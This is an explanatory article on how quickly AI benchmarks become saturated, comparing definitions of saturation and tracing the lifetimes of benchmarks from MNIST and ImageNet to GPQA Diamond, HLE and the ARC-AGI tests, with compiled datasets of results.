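# The shrinking time from release to saturation of AI benchmarks

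## What a benchmark is and when it counts as saturated

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The scored questions form the test set, which developers should keep out of a system's training. The score is usually the share of those questions that the system answers correctly, and a program usually calculates it by checking each answer against a key.

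A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Its lifetime is the time from its public release to that point. MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (labelled photographs) remained useful for many years, but many benchmarks from the 2020s lasted only a few years, and some only months.

Most systems now tested on benchmarks are pretrained models, which developers first train on broad data, such as web text, and then apply to many tasks. A frontier model is one whose general performance is at or near the best of its time. Saturation concerns only frontier models, so a test that can no longer rank them may still rank weaker ones.

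Many benchmark makers also report a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same test. The group might be crowd workers, students or professors, and the score means little unless the reader knows which. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks in which models answer questions about images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and just one stated how much time the people had.

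### Three definitions

The loosest definition of saturation is that the best model has passed the human baseline. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, uses this idea in its main chart of technical progress, which shows each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline. A line crosses 100% when the best model overtakes people on that test. This definition is easy to understand, but it can't give a lifetime for a benchmark without a human baseline, and the differences between models' scores can keep growing long after the models have passed people. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) reject the human baseline as a criterion for both reasons.

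Under a stricter definition, a benchmark is saturated when the best score is close to the ceiling, the highest score anyone can reach in practice, leaving too little room to measure further gains. Applying this definition requires an estimate of the ceiling, which few benchmarks have, and a threshold for how close the score must be.

The definition of saturation closest to a benchmark's purpose is that the benchmark can no longer separate the top models. The AI Index defines saturation in roughly these terms, whatever its chart shows. Akhtar and colleagues make the idea exact with a statistical test. In the textbook form of such a test, a score *s* on *n* questions has a standard error of about √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), because another draw of similar questions would give a slightly different score. If the gap between two models is smaller than 1.96 times the standard error of their difference,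 the test cannot rank them with 95% confidence. Two models that score around 90% need to be about six points apart on 200 questions, while a gap of less than one point is enough on 10,000. Akhtar and colleagues compare the best model with the fifth best, but they replace *n* in the formula with its square root so that very large benchmarks don't look unsaturated merely because of their size. This widens the margin to about 22 points for the same two models on 200 questions. They use the result to build a numerical index of saturation.

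Akhtar and colleagues also require the top models to be near the ceiling. Without that condition, a test on which every model did equally badly would count as saturated. They call it stagnation when scores bunch together, and may stop rising, well below the ceiling. Stagnation may come from a weakness that current models share, noise in the scores, or a defect in the test, and a new kind of model can end it. Saturation and stagnation are hard to tell apart in practice because the ceiling is rarely known. The researchers use the highest score so far instead, so their index can also be high for a stagnated benchmark.

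### Why the ceiling can lie below 100%

A system that solved every problem correctly would still lose marks wherever the answer key is wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) gives many examples of benchmark errors. One GSM8K problem asks how much money four girls raised for a carnival. The amounts add up to $2,180, but the key has $2,280. An econometrics question in MMLU refers to a "question 21" that the test-taker never sees. Other errors come from the grading program, which in one case accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

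If 5% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a flawless solver scores about 95%, and a model can score higher only by matching the key's errors. When models score close to that limit, the faulty questions can decide their ranking. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the faulty questions were revised and second from the top afterward.

The AI Index reports "invalid question rates" from 2% on MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K, which it credits to Truong and colleagues. These rates cover only 50 questions per benchmark, chosen because they looked faulty, so they don't show how common faulty questions are overall. To spare experts from reading thousands of questions, Truong and colleagues collected the answers of 40 to 91 models on each of nine benchmarks and looked for questions that did not fit the rest. If a test measures a single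 ability, models that get one question right should tend to get the others right too, so a question with a low or negative correlation with the others is suspect. Experts then inspected the 50 most suspect questions in each benchmark. The share they confirmed as faulty, labelled "Precision@50" on the axis of the AI Index's chart, measures how well the method finds bad questions.

The AI Index also appears to have misread counts as percentages. With 50 questions, each question is worth 2%, so every percentage must be even, yet its chart shows 9%, 23% and 31%. In the original figure, the numbers beside the bars are counts, so GSM8K's 42 means 42 questions out of 50, or 84%. This matches the "up to 84%" in the paper's abstract.

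The counts give a minimum share of faulty questions for each benchmark. In the five MMLU subjects, 31 of 565 questions were found faulty, so the share is at least 5%. GSM8K has estimates for the whole test. Truong and colleagues cite a rate of about 5% in their introduction, but the annotations they work with mark 88 of 997 questions as invalid, nearly 9%, and their own expert found 16 more. When they looked at the first 100 questions and also counted grading faults, about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of the grader. So part of the gap between a top score and 100% can come from the grading software a particular evaluator uses.

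Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, audited FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and corrected errors in 42% of its problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores went up, and the ranking of models stayed much the same.

### GPQA Diamond, one test with several lifetimes

GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, released in November 2023. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field got 34% right after spending more than half an hour per question on average, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page, the makers chose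 questions that expert validators had answered correctly and that at most one of three non-experts had. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out.

Sources give human baselines of about 65%, 70% and 81% for GPQA. The 65% is the accuracy of experts answering questions in their own field, measured across the full set of 448 questions. It rises to 74% when clear mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect are discounted. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page wrongly gives the 65% as a score on the 198-question Diamond subset.

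The 70% figure comes from OpenAI. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its model o1, says that the company recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and that o1 was the first model to beat them. *Nature* put the experts' score at "just under 70%", in a passage reproduced in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page gives 69.7% but credits it to the original GPQA paper, probably by mistake.

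The 81% is the accuracy of the original expert validators on the Diamond questions. The figure is 81.2% in the AI Index and 81.3% in the benchmark directory LabIndex. The validators' answers decided which questions went into the subset, and a question they got wrong was more likely to be left out, so the figure overstates their accuracy. Some questions that an expert missed must still have been included, since the figure is below 100%. OpenAI's recruits had no part in the selection and scored about eleven points lower on the same test. The selection effect would lead one to expect a lower score, though the two groups may also have differed in skill or effort. Of the three figures, 70% looks like the best guide to how a newly recruited expert would do on these questions, even though it comes from the developer of the model that exceeded it.

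The choice of baseline moves the lifetime by a few months. The choice of definition moves it by a year or more:

| Definition of saturation | When GPQA Diamond met it | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Best model passes a human baseline of 65% or 70% | By September 2024, with o1 at 77.3% (OpenAI) | About 10 months |
| Best model passes a human baseline of 81% | Late 2024, with OpenAI's o3 at 87.7% (Stanford HAI) | About 13 months |
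| Best score approaches the ceiling | Winter of 2025, with a best score of about 93% (Epoch AI, Stanford HAI) | About 2 years |
| Top models near the ceiling can no longer be separated | Between the end of 2025 and September 2026 (scores from Vals AI) | 2 to nearly 3 years |

The date for the ceiling is a judgement by Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team. Nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an estimate that between 74% and 100% of the Diamond answers are correct, too wide a range to be much use. According to LabIndex, Epoch AI put the share of possibly invalid questions at about 8%. That would suggest a ceiling of about 92%, but the best models have since passed it. LLM Reference's *GPQA* page lists an October 2026 run of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 96.4%, or about seven questions missed. Either fewer questions are faulty than Epoch AI thought,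 or models' answers sometimes match a faulty key.

When GPQA stopped separating the top models depends on which models are compared. Among the 2025 models in Vals AI's table, the best scored 91.7% and the fifth best 86.6%, a gap of about five points. The textbook formula for 198 questions gives a margin of error of about six points for that pair, so the test could no longer rank them with confidence. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described GPQA as "clearly saturated". By September the leader in Vals AI's table had scored 95.5%, and its lead over each of the next 23 models was within the margin of error given by the same formula. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new releases. The calculation is rough because it ignores the fact that all the models answer the same questions, and a question-by-question comparison would be somewhat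 more precise.

The way evaluators run the test can change a score by far more than these gaps. GPT-5.1 scored 86.6% at Vals AI but 65.2% in a December 2025 run by the UK AI Security Institute, presumably because it reasoned much less before answering in the institute's run.

In 2024, progress on GPQA Diamond also came closer to stagnation than to saturation, though the two could have been confused. Four leading chat models of that year, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2 and GPT-4o, have scores between 50% and 59% in Vals AI's table. With 198 questions, even the difference between the highest and lowest of these scores is within the margin of error. Someone who looked only at whether the test could separate the top models might have retired it. OpenAI's o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored 77.3% and opened a wide gap again.

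This benchmark was durable by recent standards. Burnham cites it as one that outlived a change in the kind of model it was built for, and points to the money and expert labour that went into it. The AI Index describes the more usual case, in which evaluations "intended to be challenging for years" are saturated in months. Some of the contrast with MNIST and ImageNet may come from using different definitions of saturation for old and new tests. Still, benchmark lifetimes appear to have shortened, and people disagree about whether the cause is general pretrained models, faster progress in AI, the way people design benchmarks, or the effort developers now direct at them.

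## How long individual benchmarks lasted

The table below covers 14 well-known benchmarks from release to their latest scores. For MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet it gives error rates, so lower is better. The times in brackets show how long it took from a benchmark's release to the month when a system first matched or passed the human baseline. The dates when scores came near the ceiling are partly a matter of judgement.

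| Benchmark | Release | Starting score | Human baseline | Baseline matched or passed | Near the ceiling | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (error) | 1998 | 0.7–0.8% | About 0.2% | Roughly matched February 2012 (14 years) | 2012 | 0.09% (2020) |
| Switchboard (word error) | 2000 (test set) | About 14% in the early 2010s | 5.9% or 5.1% | October 2016 or August 2017 (16–17 years) | By 2021 | 5.0% or lower (2021) |
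| ImageNet (top-5 error) | 2009; contest from 2010 | 28.2% (2010) | 5.1% | February 2015 (5 years from the first contest) | 2017 | 2.3% (2017, last contest) |
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 51.0 F1 | 82.3 exact match, 91.2 F1 | January 2018 on exact match (19 months), by October 2018 on F1 (28 months) | 2019 | 95.4 F1 (2020) |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | June 2019 (14 months) | Mid-2019 | 90.8 (January 2021) |
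| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | January 2021 (20 months) | January 2021 | 91.3 (October 2022) |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | About 20% (2020 contest) | 85% (prize target) | December 2024 (5 years) | 2025 | 90.5% (December 2025) |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 43.9% | 89.8% | December 2023 (39 months) | 2024 | 90.2% (2025) |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% | 70% or 81% | September or late 2024 (10 or 13 months) | Winter of 2025 | 96.4% (October 2026) |
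| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33.2% | No standard figure | – | Unclear | 76.8% on a shared setup (February 2026) |
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | Under 2% | None for the full set | – | Not by December 2025 | 40.3% (December 2025, before the audit) |
| HLE | January 2025 | 8% | None for the full set | – | Not saturated | 74.2% with tools (November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% | About 60% (average participant) | By February 2026 (11 months) | November 2026 | 95.8% (November 2026) |
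| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% | 100% | November 2026 (8 months), adapted setup only | Not saturated on the standard setup | 79% standard, 100% adapted (November 2026) |

### Before 2016

MNIST is usually dated to 1998, when Yann LeCun and colleagues described it in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, though its images had been assembled by 1994. It tests whether a program can name the digit in each of 10,000 small images. The best methods in the 1998 paper already misread only 0.7% to 0.8% of them, which left less than one percentage point for later improvement. The error rate fell to about 0.4% in the mid-2000s and 0.27% in 2011. In February 2012, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported a rate of 0.23%, achieved by averaging the predictions of 35 neural networks. The paper described this as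 the first result close to the human error rate of about 0.2%.

The system made 23 mistakes on MNIST, where people would make about 20. Its second guess was correct on 20 of the 23, and many of the misread images had broken strokes or wrong labels. MNIST lasted about 14 years if saturation means roughly matching human accuracy, but it was already saturated at release if coming within one percentage point of the human baseline is enough. It stayed useful because 10,000 images are enough to distinguish an error rate of 0.8% from one of 0.4%.

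Switchboard consists of telephone conversations between strangers, which researchers began collecting in the early 1990s. The usual test set dates from 2000 and comes from NIST, the US standards agency. Systems are scored by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that the lowest error rate fell from 14% to 5.8% in a few years.

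The date when machines matched people at transcribing conversational speech depends on which estimate of human error is used. Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4%, which Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, traced to a "personal communication" of uncertain origin. They added the test recordings, without comment, to the weekly workload of Microsoft's professional transcribers and measured an error rate of 5.9%. Microsoft's system had an error rate of 5.8%, which amounts to about 20 fewer errors on a test of about 21,000 words.

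Five months later, Saon and colleagues at IBM repeated the measurement with three transcribers and a fourth who checked their work. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1%. IBM's system had an error rate of 5.5%, lower than that of Microsoft's transcribers but higher than that of IBM's best transcriber. Microsoft's system matched the 5.1% in August 2017. In 2021, Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury at IBM judged in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* that systems had practically reached the limit of the test.

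The choice of transcribers shifted the Switchboard date by only ten months, but it mattered far more on CallHome, a companion set of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft reported error rates of 11.3% for people and 11.0% for its system, which looked like parity. IBM reported 6.8% for its best transcriber and 10.3% for its system, a gap of 3.5 points. Saon and colleagues also point out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the training recordings, which makes the test easier for machines.

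ImageNet came out in 2009, and an annual contest on 1,000 of its categories ran from 2010 to 2017. Each system had five guesses per image, and the image counted as an error if none matched the label. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when a deep neural network won for the first time, and to 6.7% in 2014. The human baseline of 5.1% comes mainly from one trained annotator, Andrej Karpathy, who labelled 1,500 test images. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft beat that baseline in February 2015 with an error rate of 4.94%, and the winner of the last contest reached 2.3%.

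Many charts of ImageNet, including Our World in Data's *ImageNet* (2024), track top-1 accuracy, a stricter measure that counts only the system's first guess. The best top-1 accuracy was still about 91% in 2022, so the benchmark appears to have had room left on that measure years after the contest closed. Stanford HAI compares systems with people on top-5 accuracy, which allows five guesses. ImageNet lasted about five years if its lifetime ends when systems reached the human baseline, and seven or more if it ends when scores neared the ceiling.

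### 2016 to 2020

SQuAD 1.1 has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a stretch of text in the passage. Its two scores are exact match, the share of answers identical to a reference answer, and F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. The benchmark came out in June 2016 with a simple model that scored 51.0 on F1. Systems from Alibaba and Microsoft passed people on exact match within days of each other in January 2018. Machines were ahead on F1 by October, when Google's BERT, an early pretrained model, scored 93.2 against 91.2 for people. The benchmark therefore lasted 19 months by exact match and 28 months by F1.

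*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing tests of English into a single score. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, and whether one sentence follows from another. Four of the datasets had private test labels, and anyone who wanted a score had to upload answers to a website. The average score at launch was 70.0. Before the end of 2018, OpenAI's first GPT reached 72.8 and BERT reached about 80.

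GLUE had no overall human baseline for its first year. Nangia and Bowman published one in May 2019 in *Human vs. Muppet*. They hired crowdworkers, gave them short instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and took the majority answer of five workers on each of up to 500 test examples per task. The human score was 87.1, compared with 83.9 for the best system on May 24.

Less than two weeks later, on June 6, Microsoft passed the human baseline with a score of 87.6. Much of the jump came from one task, with only 146 test examples, in which a system has to work out what a pronoun refers to. Nangia and Bowman had just reported that no system could beat a program that always gave the most common answer, which scored 65.1, and they called such tasks a blind spot of neural networks. Microsoft's new method raised the score to 89.0. Each task counts for one ninth of the average, so this gain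 added about 2.7 points. Without it, the system would have scored about 84.9, below the human baseline.

Nangia and Bowman stressed that the baseline was also low. GLUE would have lasted longer with a baseline from trained experts. Linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3 on the grammar task, compared with 66.4 for the crowdworkers. BERT beat the crowdworkers by more than 12 F1 points on a task about duplicate questions, but it had trained on 364,000 examples and the workers had seen 20. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the test examples on which all five workers agreed, the gap between people and BERT grew from 6.6 to 10.2 points.

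By July 2019 the best GLUE score was 88.4, and the benchmark's makers no longer considered it a suitable measure of progress. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) presented a replacement in *SuperGLUE*. They kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and chose the others from about 30 proposals, dropping any that BERT already did well or that people could do only with long training. Their best system scored 71.5 and people scored 89.8, a gap they expected to be "challenging to close".

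### Did SuperGLUE fall faster than GLUE?

In the Contextual AI blog post *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), Douwe Kiela and colleagues wrote that GLUE was saturated within a year and that the same happened "even faster" to SuperGLUE. Models did get close to the human baseline faster on SuperGLUE than on GLUE, but they did not pass it faster.

| | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from starting score to human baseline | 17.1 points | 18.3 points |
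| Share of that distance covered after about six months | About 60% | 95% |
| Best score within one point of the baseline | About 13 months | Under 6 months |
| Best score above the baseline | 14 months | 20 months |

GLUE and SuperGLUE make a good comparison because they started almost equally far from their human baselines. SuperGLUE scores rose very quickly at first. Facebook's RoBERTa had raised the top score to 84.6 by the summer of 2019. In October, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reported a score of 88.9 for Google's T5, 0.9 points below the human baseline. GLUE scores came that close to their baseline only between May 24 and June 6, 2019, when the benchmark was more than a year old.

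Gaining the last point on SuperGLUE then took more than 14 months. A leaderboard chart in Microsoft's conference slides on *DeBERTa* shows T5 at 89.3, still short of the baseline. Google's T5 + Meena scored 90.2 on January 5, 2021, according to Endicott in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*. Microsoft's DeBERTa followed a day later. Microsoft reported 89.9 for the single model and 90.3 for several models combined.

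Part of the disagreement may come from different starting dates. VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* dates SuperGLUE's release to late 2019, which would mean models reached the human baseline in little more than a year, but Wang and colleagues published the benchmark in May of that year. The figure of "within a year" for GLUE is also slightly short, since Microsoft's record came more than 13 months after the GLUE paper.

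One can still defend the claim by questioning the human baseline. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) reports that some of SuperGLUE's human scores come from only 100 test examples per task. A score of 90% on 100 examples has a margin of error of about six points. Averaging over eight tasks reduces the error, but a 0.1-point lead is still far too small to show that a model is better than people, and a 0.9-point deficit doesn't clearly show that it is worse.

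T5's results on the separate tasks are another reason to doubt the description of its average as "almost human". On one reading test it answered 63.3% of questions completely correctly, against 51.9% for people, though T5's developers suspected that the scoring of the reading tests favoured machines. T5 scored lower than people on judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (76.9 against 80.0) and on pronouns (93.8 against 100). So October 2019 is a reasonable date for SuperGLUE's saturation if saturation means that a test has little room left for improvement. But Kiela and colleagues defined saturation as surpassing human performance, and by that definition SuperGLUE lasted about six months longer than GLUE.

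### 2020 to now

MMLU appeared in September 2020. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports scores of 43.9% for GPT-3 at the benchmark's release, 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. MMLU's creators estimated that experts would score 89.8%. Google's Gemini Ultra was the first model to pass that estimate, with 90.0% in December 2023. For that score, Google had the model answer each question 32 times and took the most common answer where enough of them agreed. With the usual format of five worked examples, the same model scored 83.7%, below GPT-4.

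Lee puts MMLU's practical ceiling at about 93%, because around 6.5% of its questions contain errors. Frontier models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and he thinks the differences within that range could be noise. Companies have largely stopped reporting MMLU scores. The benchmark lasted a little over three years if saturation means matching the human baseline, and up to four if it means reaching the ceiling.

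OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. It is a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub that OpenAI had people check for clarity and fair grading. The best system at the time solved 33.2% of them. Stanford HAI writes that performance rose from about 60% in 2024 to "close to 100%" in 2025. These figures must be percentages of a human baseline rather than of problems solved, since the same report lists a best score of 76.8% in February 2026.

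That score belongs to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a setup shared by all models. Anthropic had reported 80.9% on its own setup in November 2025, so the surrounding software accounts for about four points. On the shared setup, the top model led the fifth by four points in February 2026. The standard margin of error for the difference between two such scores on 500 problems is a little over five points, so the test could no longer reliably separate the top five. It is unclear whether they were also near the highest achievable score. Some of the remaining problems may have been faulty, or the models may have stopped improving on problems that could still be solved.

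When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, no model solved more than 2% of its problems. OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 a month later, and in December 2025 it reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 on the main part of the benchmark. These results predate an audit that corrected many of the problems, so they probably understate what the models could do. In May 2026 Epoch AI wrote that AI had not yet saturated every benchmark aimed at top human experts, though progress was rapid. It had also started a companion set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, of questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve.

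Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a collection of expert-level questions from dozens of subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8% on the full set. The 13.4% that Lee gives as the score at release came from o3-mini, which OpenAI launched about a week after the exam appeared. Stanford HAI gives the best result for 2025 as 38.3%, and Lee gives the best result in April 2026 as 44.7%.

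In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 74.2% on HLE for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Part of the rise since April may come from the tools, which can help a model look things up and calculate. HLE's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. In October, Artificial Analysis measured a score of 68% on HLE-Diamond for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. HLE is not saturated on these figures, though its ceiling is uncertain.

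The three ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that require very little knowledge. In the first two, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with harder puzzles of this kind, on which human participants averaged about 60%. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3. In Stanford HAI's figures for February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% and several other models scored above 60%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

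ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small interactive environments that a system must explore to find out what to do. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that people could solve all the environments, while frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but only 70.3% on the standard one. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Models can still improve on that setup, so dating the test's saturation from the 100% score alone would be misleading.

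### Exceptions to the trend

The biggest drop in the table is between the benchmarks released before 2016 and those released later. Models took five to 17 years to reach the human baseline on the early ones. From SQuAD 1.1 to MMLU, the intervals don't get steadily shorter. In order of release, they are 19 months (on exact match), 14 months, 20 months, five years and 39 months. Models reached the baseline in about a year or less only on GPQA Diamond and the later ARC-AGI tests, and the figure for ARC-AGI-3 depends on the adapted setup.

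MMLU is the clearest exception among the language tests. It took nearly three times as long as GLUE to reach its human baseline, even though it came out more than two years later and developers tested nearly every major model on it. GLUE's baseline came from crowdworkers with 20 practice examples, while MMLU's is an estimate of expert performance. If GLUE had also used an expert baseline, the difference in time would probably be smaller.

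ARC-AGI-1 lasted as long as ImageNet, but while ImageNet's error rate fell almost every year, general models barely improved on ARC-AGI-1 for most of that time. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only about 5% in 2024. Programs written for the puzzles did better, rising from about 20% in a 2020 contest to 55.5% in late 2024. General models improved rapidly once developers had trained them to reason at length. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing, which was above the prize target of 85%.

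GPQA Diamond is an exception to the trend toward shorter lifetimes only if its lifetime is counted until scores neared the ceiling, rather than until they reached the human baseline. That took about two years, and Epoch AI credits the benchmark with "remarkable staying power". HLE may be another exception. In November 2026 it was 22 months old and its best score was still well below 100%, so by the same measure it had already lasted longer than SuperGLUE.

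The ARC-AGI series is the strongest evidence that benchmark lifetimes have shortened within a single family of tests. General models started near zero on all three tests, and the time to reach the stated human level fell from five years on the first to 11 months on the second and eight months on the third. The comparison is still loose, because the human level is a prize target for the first test, an average participant's score for the second and a perfect score for the third. No model had achieved a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup by November 2026.

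## Compiled datasets of benchmark results

Histories of single benchmarks favour famous ones, which may not represent the rest. Several research groups have therefore collected results for larger or differently chosen sets. Most groups convert scores to a common scale to compare tests with different scoring rules, and the choice of scale affects what the data appear to show. Some datasets record scores over time, so a reader can work out how long a benchmark took to saturate. Others give only the number of benchmarks that were saturated at the time of the study.

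### From the starting score to the human baseline

The best-known chart of benchmark saturation is in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a platform where people write test questions that current models get wrong. The chart plots six benchmarks: MNIST, Switchboard, ImageNet, SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0 (which adds questions that the passage doesn't answer) and GLUE. Every line starts at −1, the score when the benchmark was new, and crosses zero when a system matches the human baseline. The lines rise much more steeply for SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0 and GLUE than for the three older benchmarks.

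Kiela and colleagues concluded that machines used to need "decades" to outperform people on a benchmark and now need a few years. "Decades" is an exaggeration, since only Switchboard took more than 20 years, and only if one counts from the first recordings in the early 1990s. The three slow benchmarks also test image and speech recognition, while the three fast ones test text understanding, so the chart doesn't show how much of the difference is due to time and how much to subject.

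In 2023, Contextual AI published an update by Kiela and three co-authors that spells out the formula:

scaled score = (X − human) / |start − human|

Here X is a system's score, "human" is the human baseline, and "start" is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. GLUE started at 70.0 and had a human baseline of 87.1, so BERT's score of about 80 becomes (80 − 87.1) / |70 − 87.1| = −7.1 / 17.1, or about −0.42. BERT had closed a little over half of the gap. Microsoft's 87.6 in June 2019 becomes +0.03. The formula only works for scores where higher is better, so an error rate must first be converted to an accuracy.

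The scaling makes the gap between the starting score and the human baseline the same size for every benchmark, although it was 46 points on MMLU, 17 on GLUE and only half a point on MNIST. A gain of a tenth of a point moves MNIST's line by 0.2 but GLUE's by only 0.006, so the steepness of a line is a poor measure of how fast scores rose. The date at which a line crosses zero depends on the human baseline but not on the starting score.

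The update added six language benchmarks: SuperGLUE, MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a short text), HumanEval (short programming problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks on which earlier models had done badly). The curves for the newer language benchmarks are slightly less steep, which is evidence against ever faster saturation. Contextual AI attributes the slower rise to harder tests and a change in procedure. After GPT-3, evaluators began giving models only a few worked examples, or none, instead of training them on the benchmark's own data. Even so, by 2023 scores on most of the new tests were close to the human baseline, and only BIG-Bench Hard lagged behind.

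Many readers know these data from Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* (2024), which covers 1998 to 2023 and sets the starting score at −100 instead of −1. It also replaces the names of the 12 benchmarks with skills, so MNIST becomes "handwriting recognition", HumanEval "code generation" and Switchboard "speech recognition". These labels are broader than what the tests measure. For example, IBM's system came close to its best human transcriber on Switchboard but not on CallHome, another speech recognition test.

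The republished series, Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), dates results only by year, which is too coarse to compare short lifetimes. GLUE's 14 months would count as one year and SuperGLUE's 20 months as two. The first decade has results only for 1998, 2002, 2003 and 2006. The series has not been extended since April 2024, so it contains none of the benchmarks that appeared after MMLU's generation, such as GPQA or HLE.

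### Scores as a percentage of the human baseline

Stanford HAI's AI Index uses a simpler scale, expressing each year's best score as a percentage of the human baseline. The 2026 chart covers 11 benchmarks from 2012 to 2025. Systems were at or above 100% on older tests such as ImageNet, SuperGLUE and MMLU. During the past year they reached or approached 100% on GPQA Diamond, on the mathematics contest AIME, and on MMMU, which asks university-level questions about images. They remained below 100% on SWE-bench Verified and on OSWorld, in which a model carries out tasks on a computer.

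OSWorld shows how the two scales differ. The best score rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, against a human baseline of about 72%. On Stanford HAI's scale, that is a rise from 17% to 92% of the human level, and on Kiela's it is a rise from −1 to about −0.10, if 12% is the starting score.

Stanford HAI's scale doesn't use the starting score, which avoids the problem with MNIST, but it has other distortions. Random guessing on GPQA Diamond scores 25%, which is already 31% of the 81% human baseline. A high human baseline also makes large differences in the number of mistakes look like a flat line just above the human level. The last winner of the ImageNet contest had an error rate of 2.3%, less than half the human rate of 5.1%, but its accuracy of 97.7% was only 103% of the human 94.9%.

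A compiled chart can also measure time from a point other than a benchmark's release. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reproduces a figure from the International AI Safety Report of 2025, in which models went from 33% to 70% on PhD-level science questions within 15 months. If the questions are from GPQA, on which models reached 70% only ten months after its release, the 15 months are not counted from that release and probably begin with a model older than the benchmark.

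### The shapes of a thousand curves

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) tried to cover all of language processing and computer vision in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. This is a much broader sample than charts of a dozen benchmarks, which may not represent the thousands of others. They took their data from Papers With Code, a website that collected results from research papers, and corrected the task categories and scoring measures by hand. The dataset has 3,765 benchmarks for 947 tasks, but only 1,935 of the benchmarks (51%) had results from three or more dates.

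For the analysis of curves, Ott and colleagues required at least five successive best results spread over at least a year. That left 654 benchmarks, about one in six. Because many benchmarks report more than one measure, such as exact match and F1, these yielded 1,079 curves. A program then sorted the curves by shape into three groups:

| Shape of the curve | Number of curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
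| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation followed by a jump | 241 | 22% |

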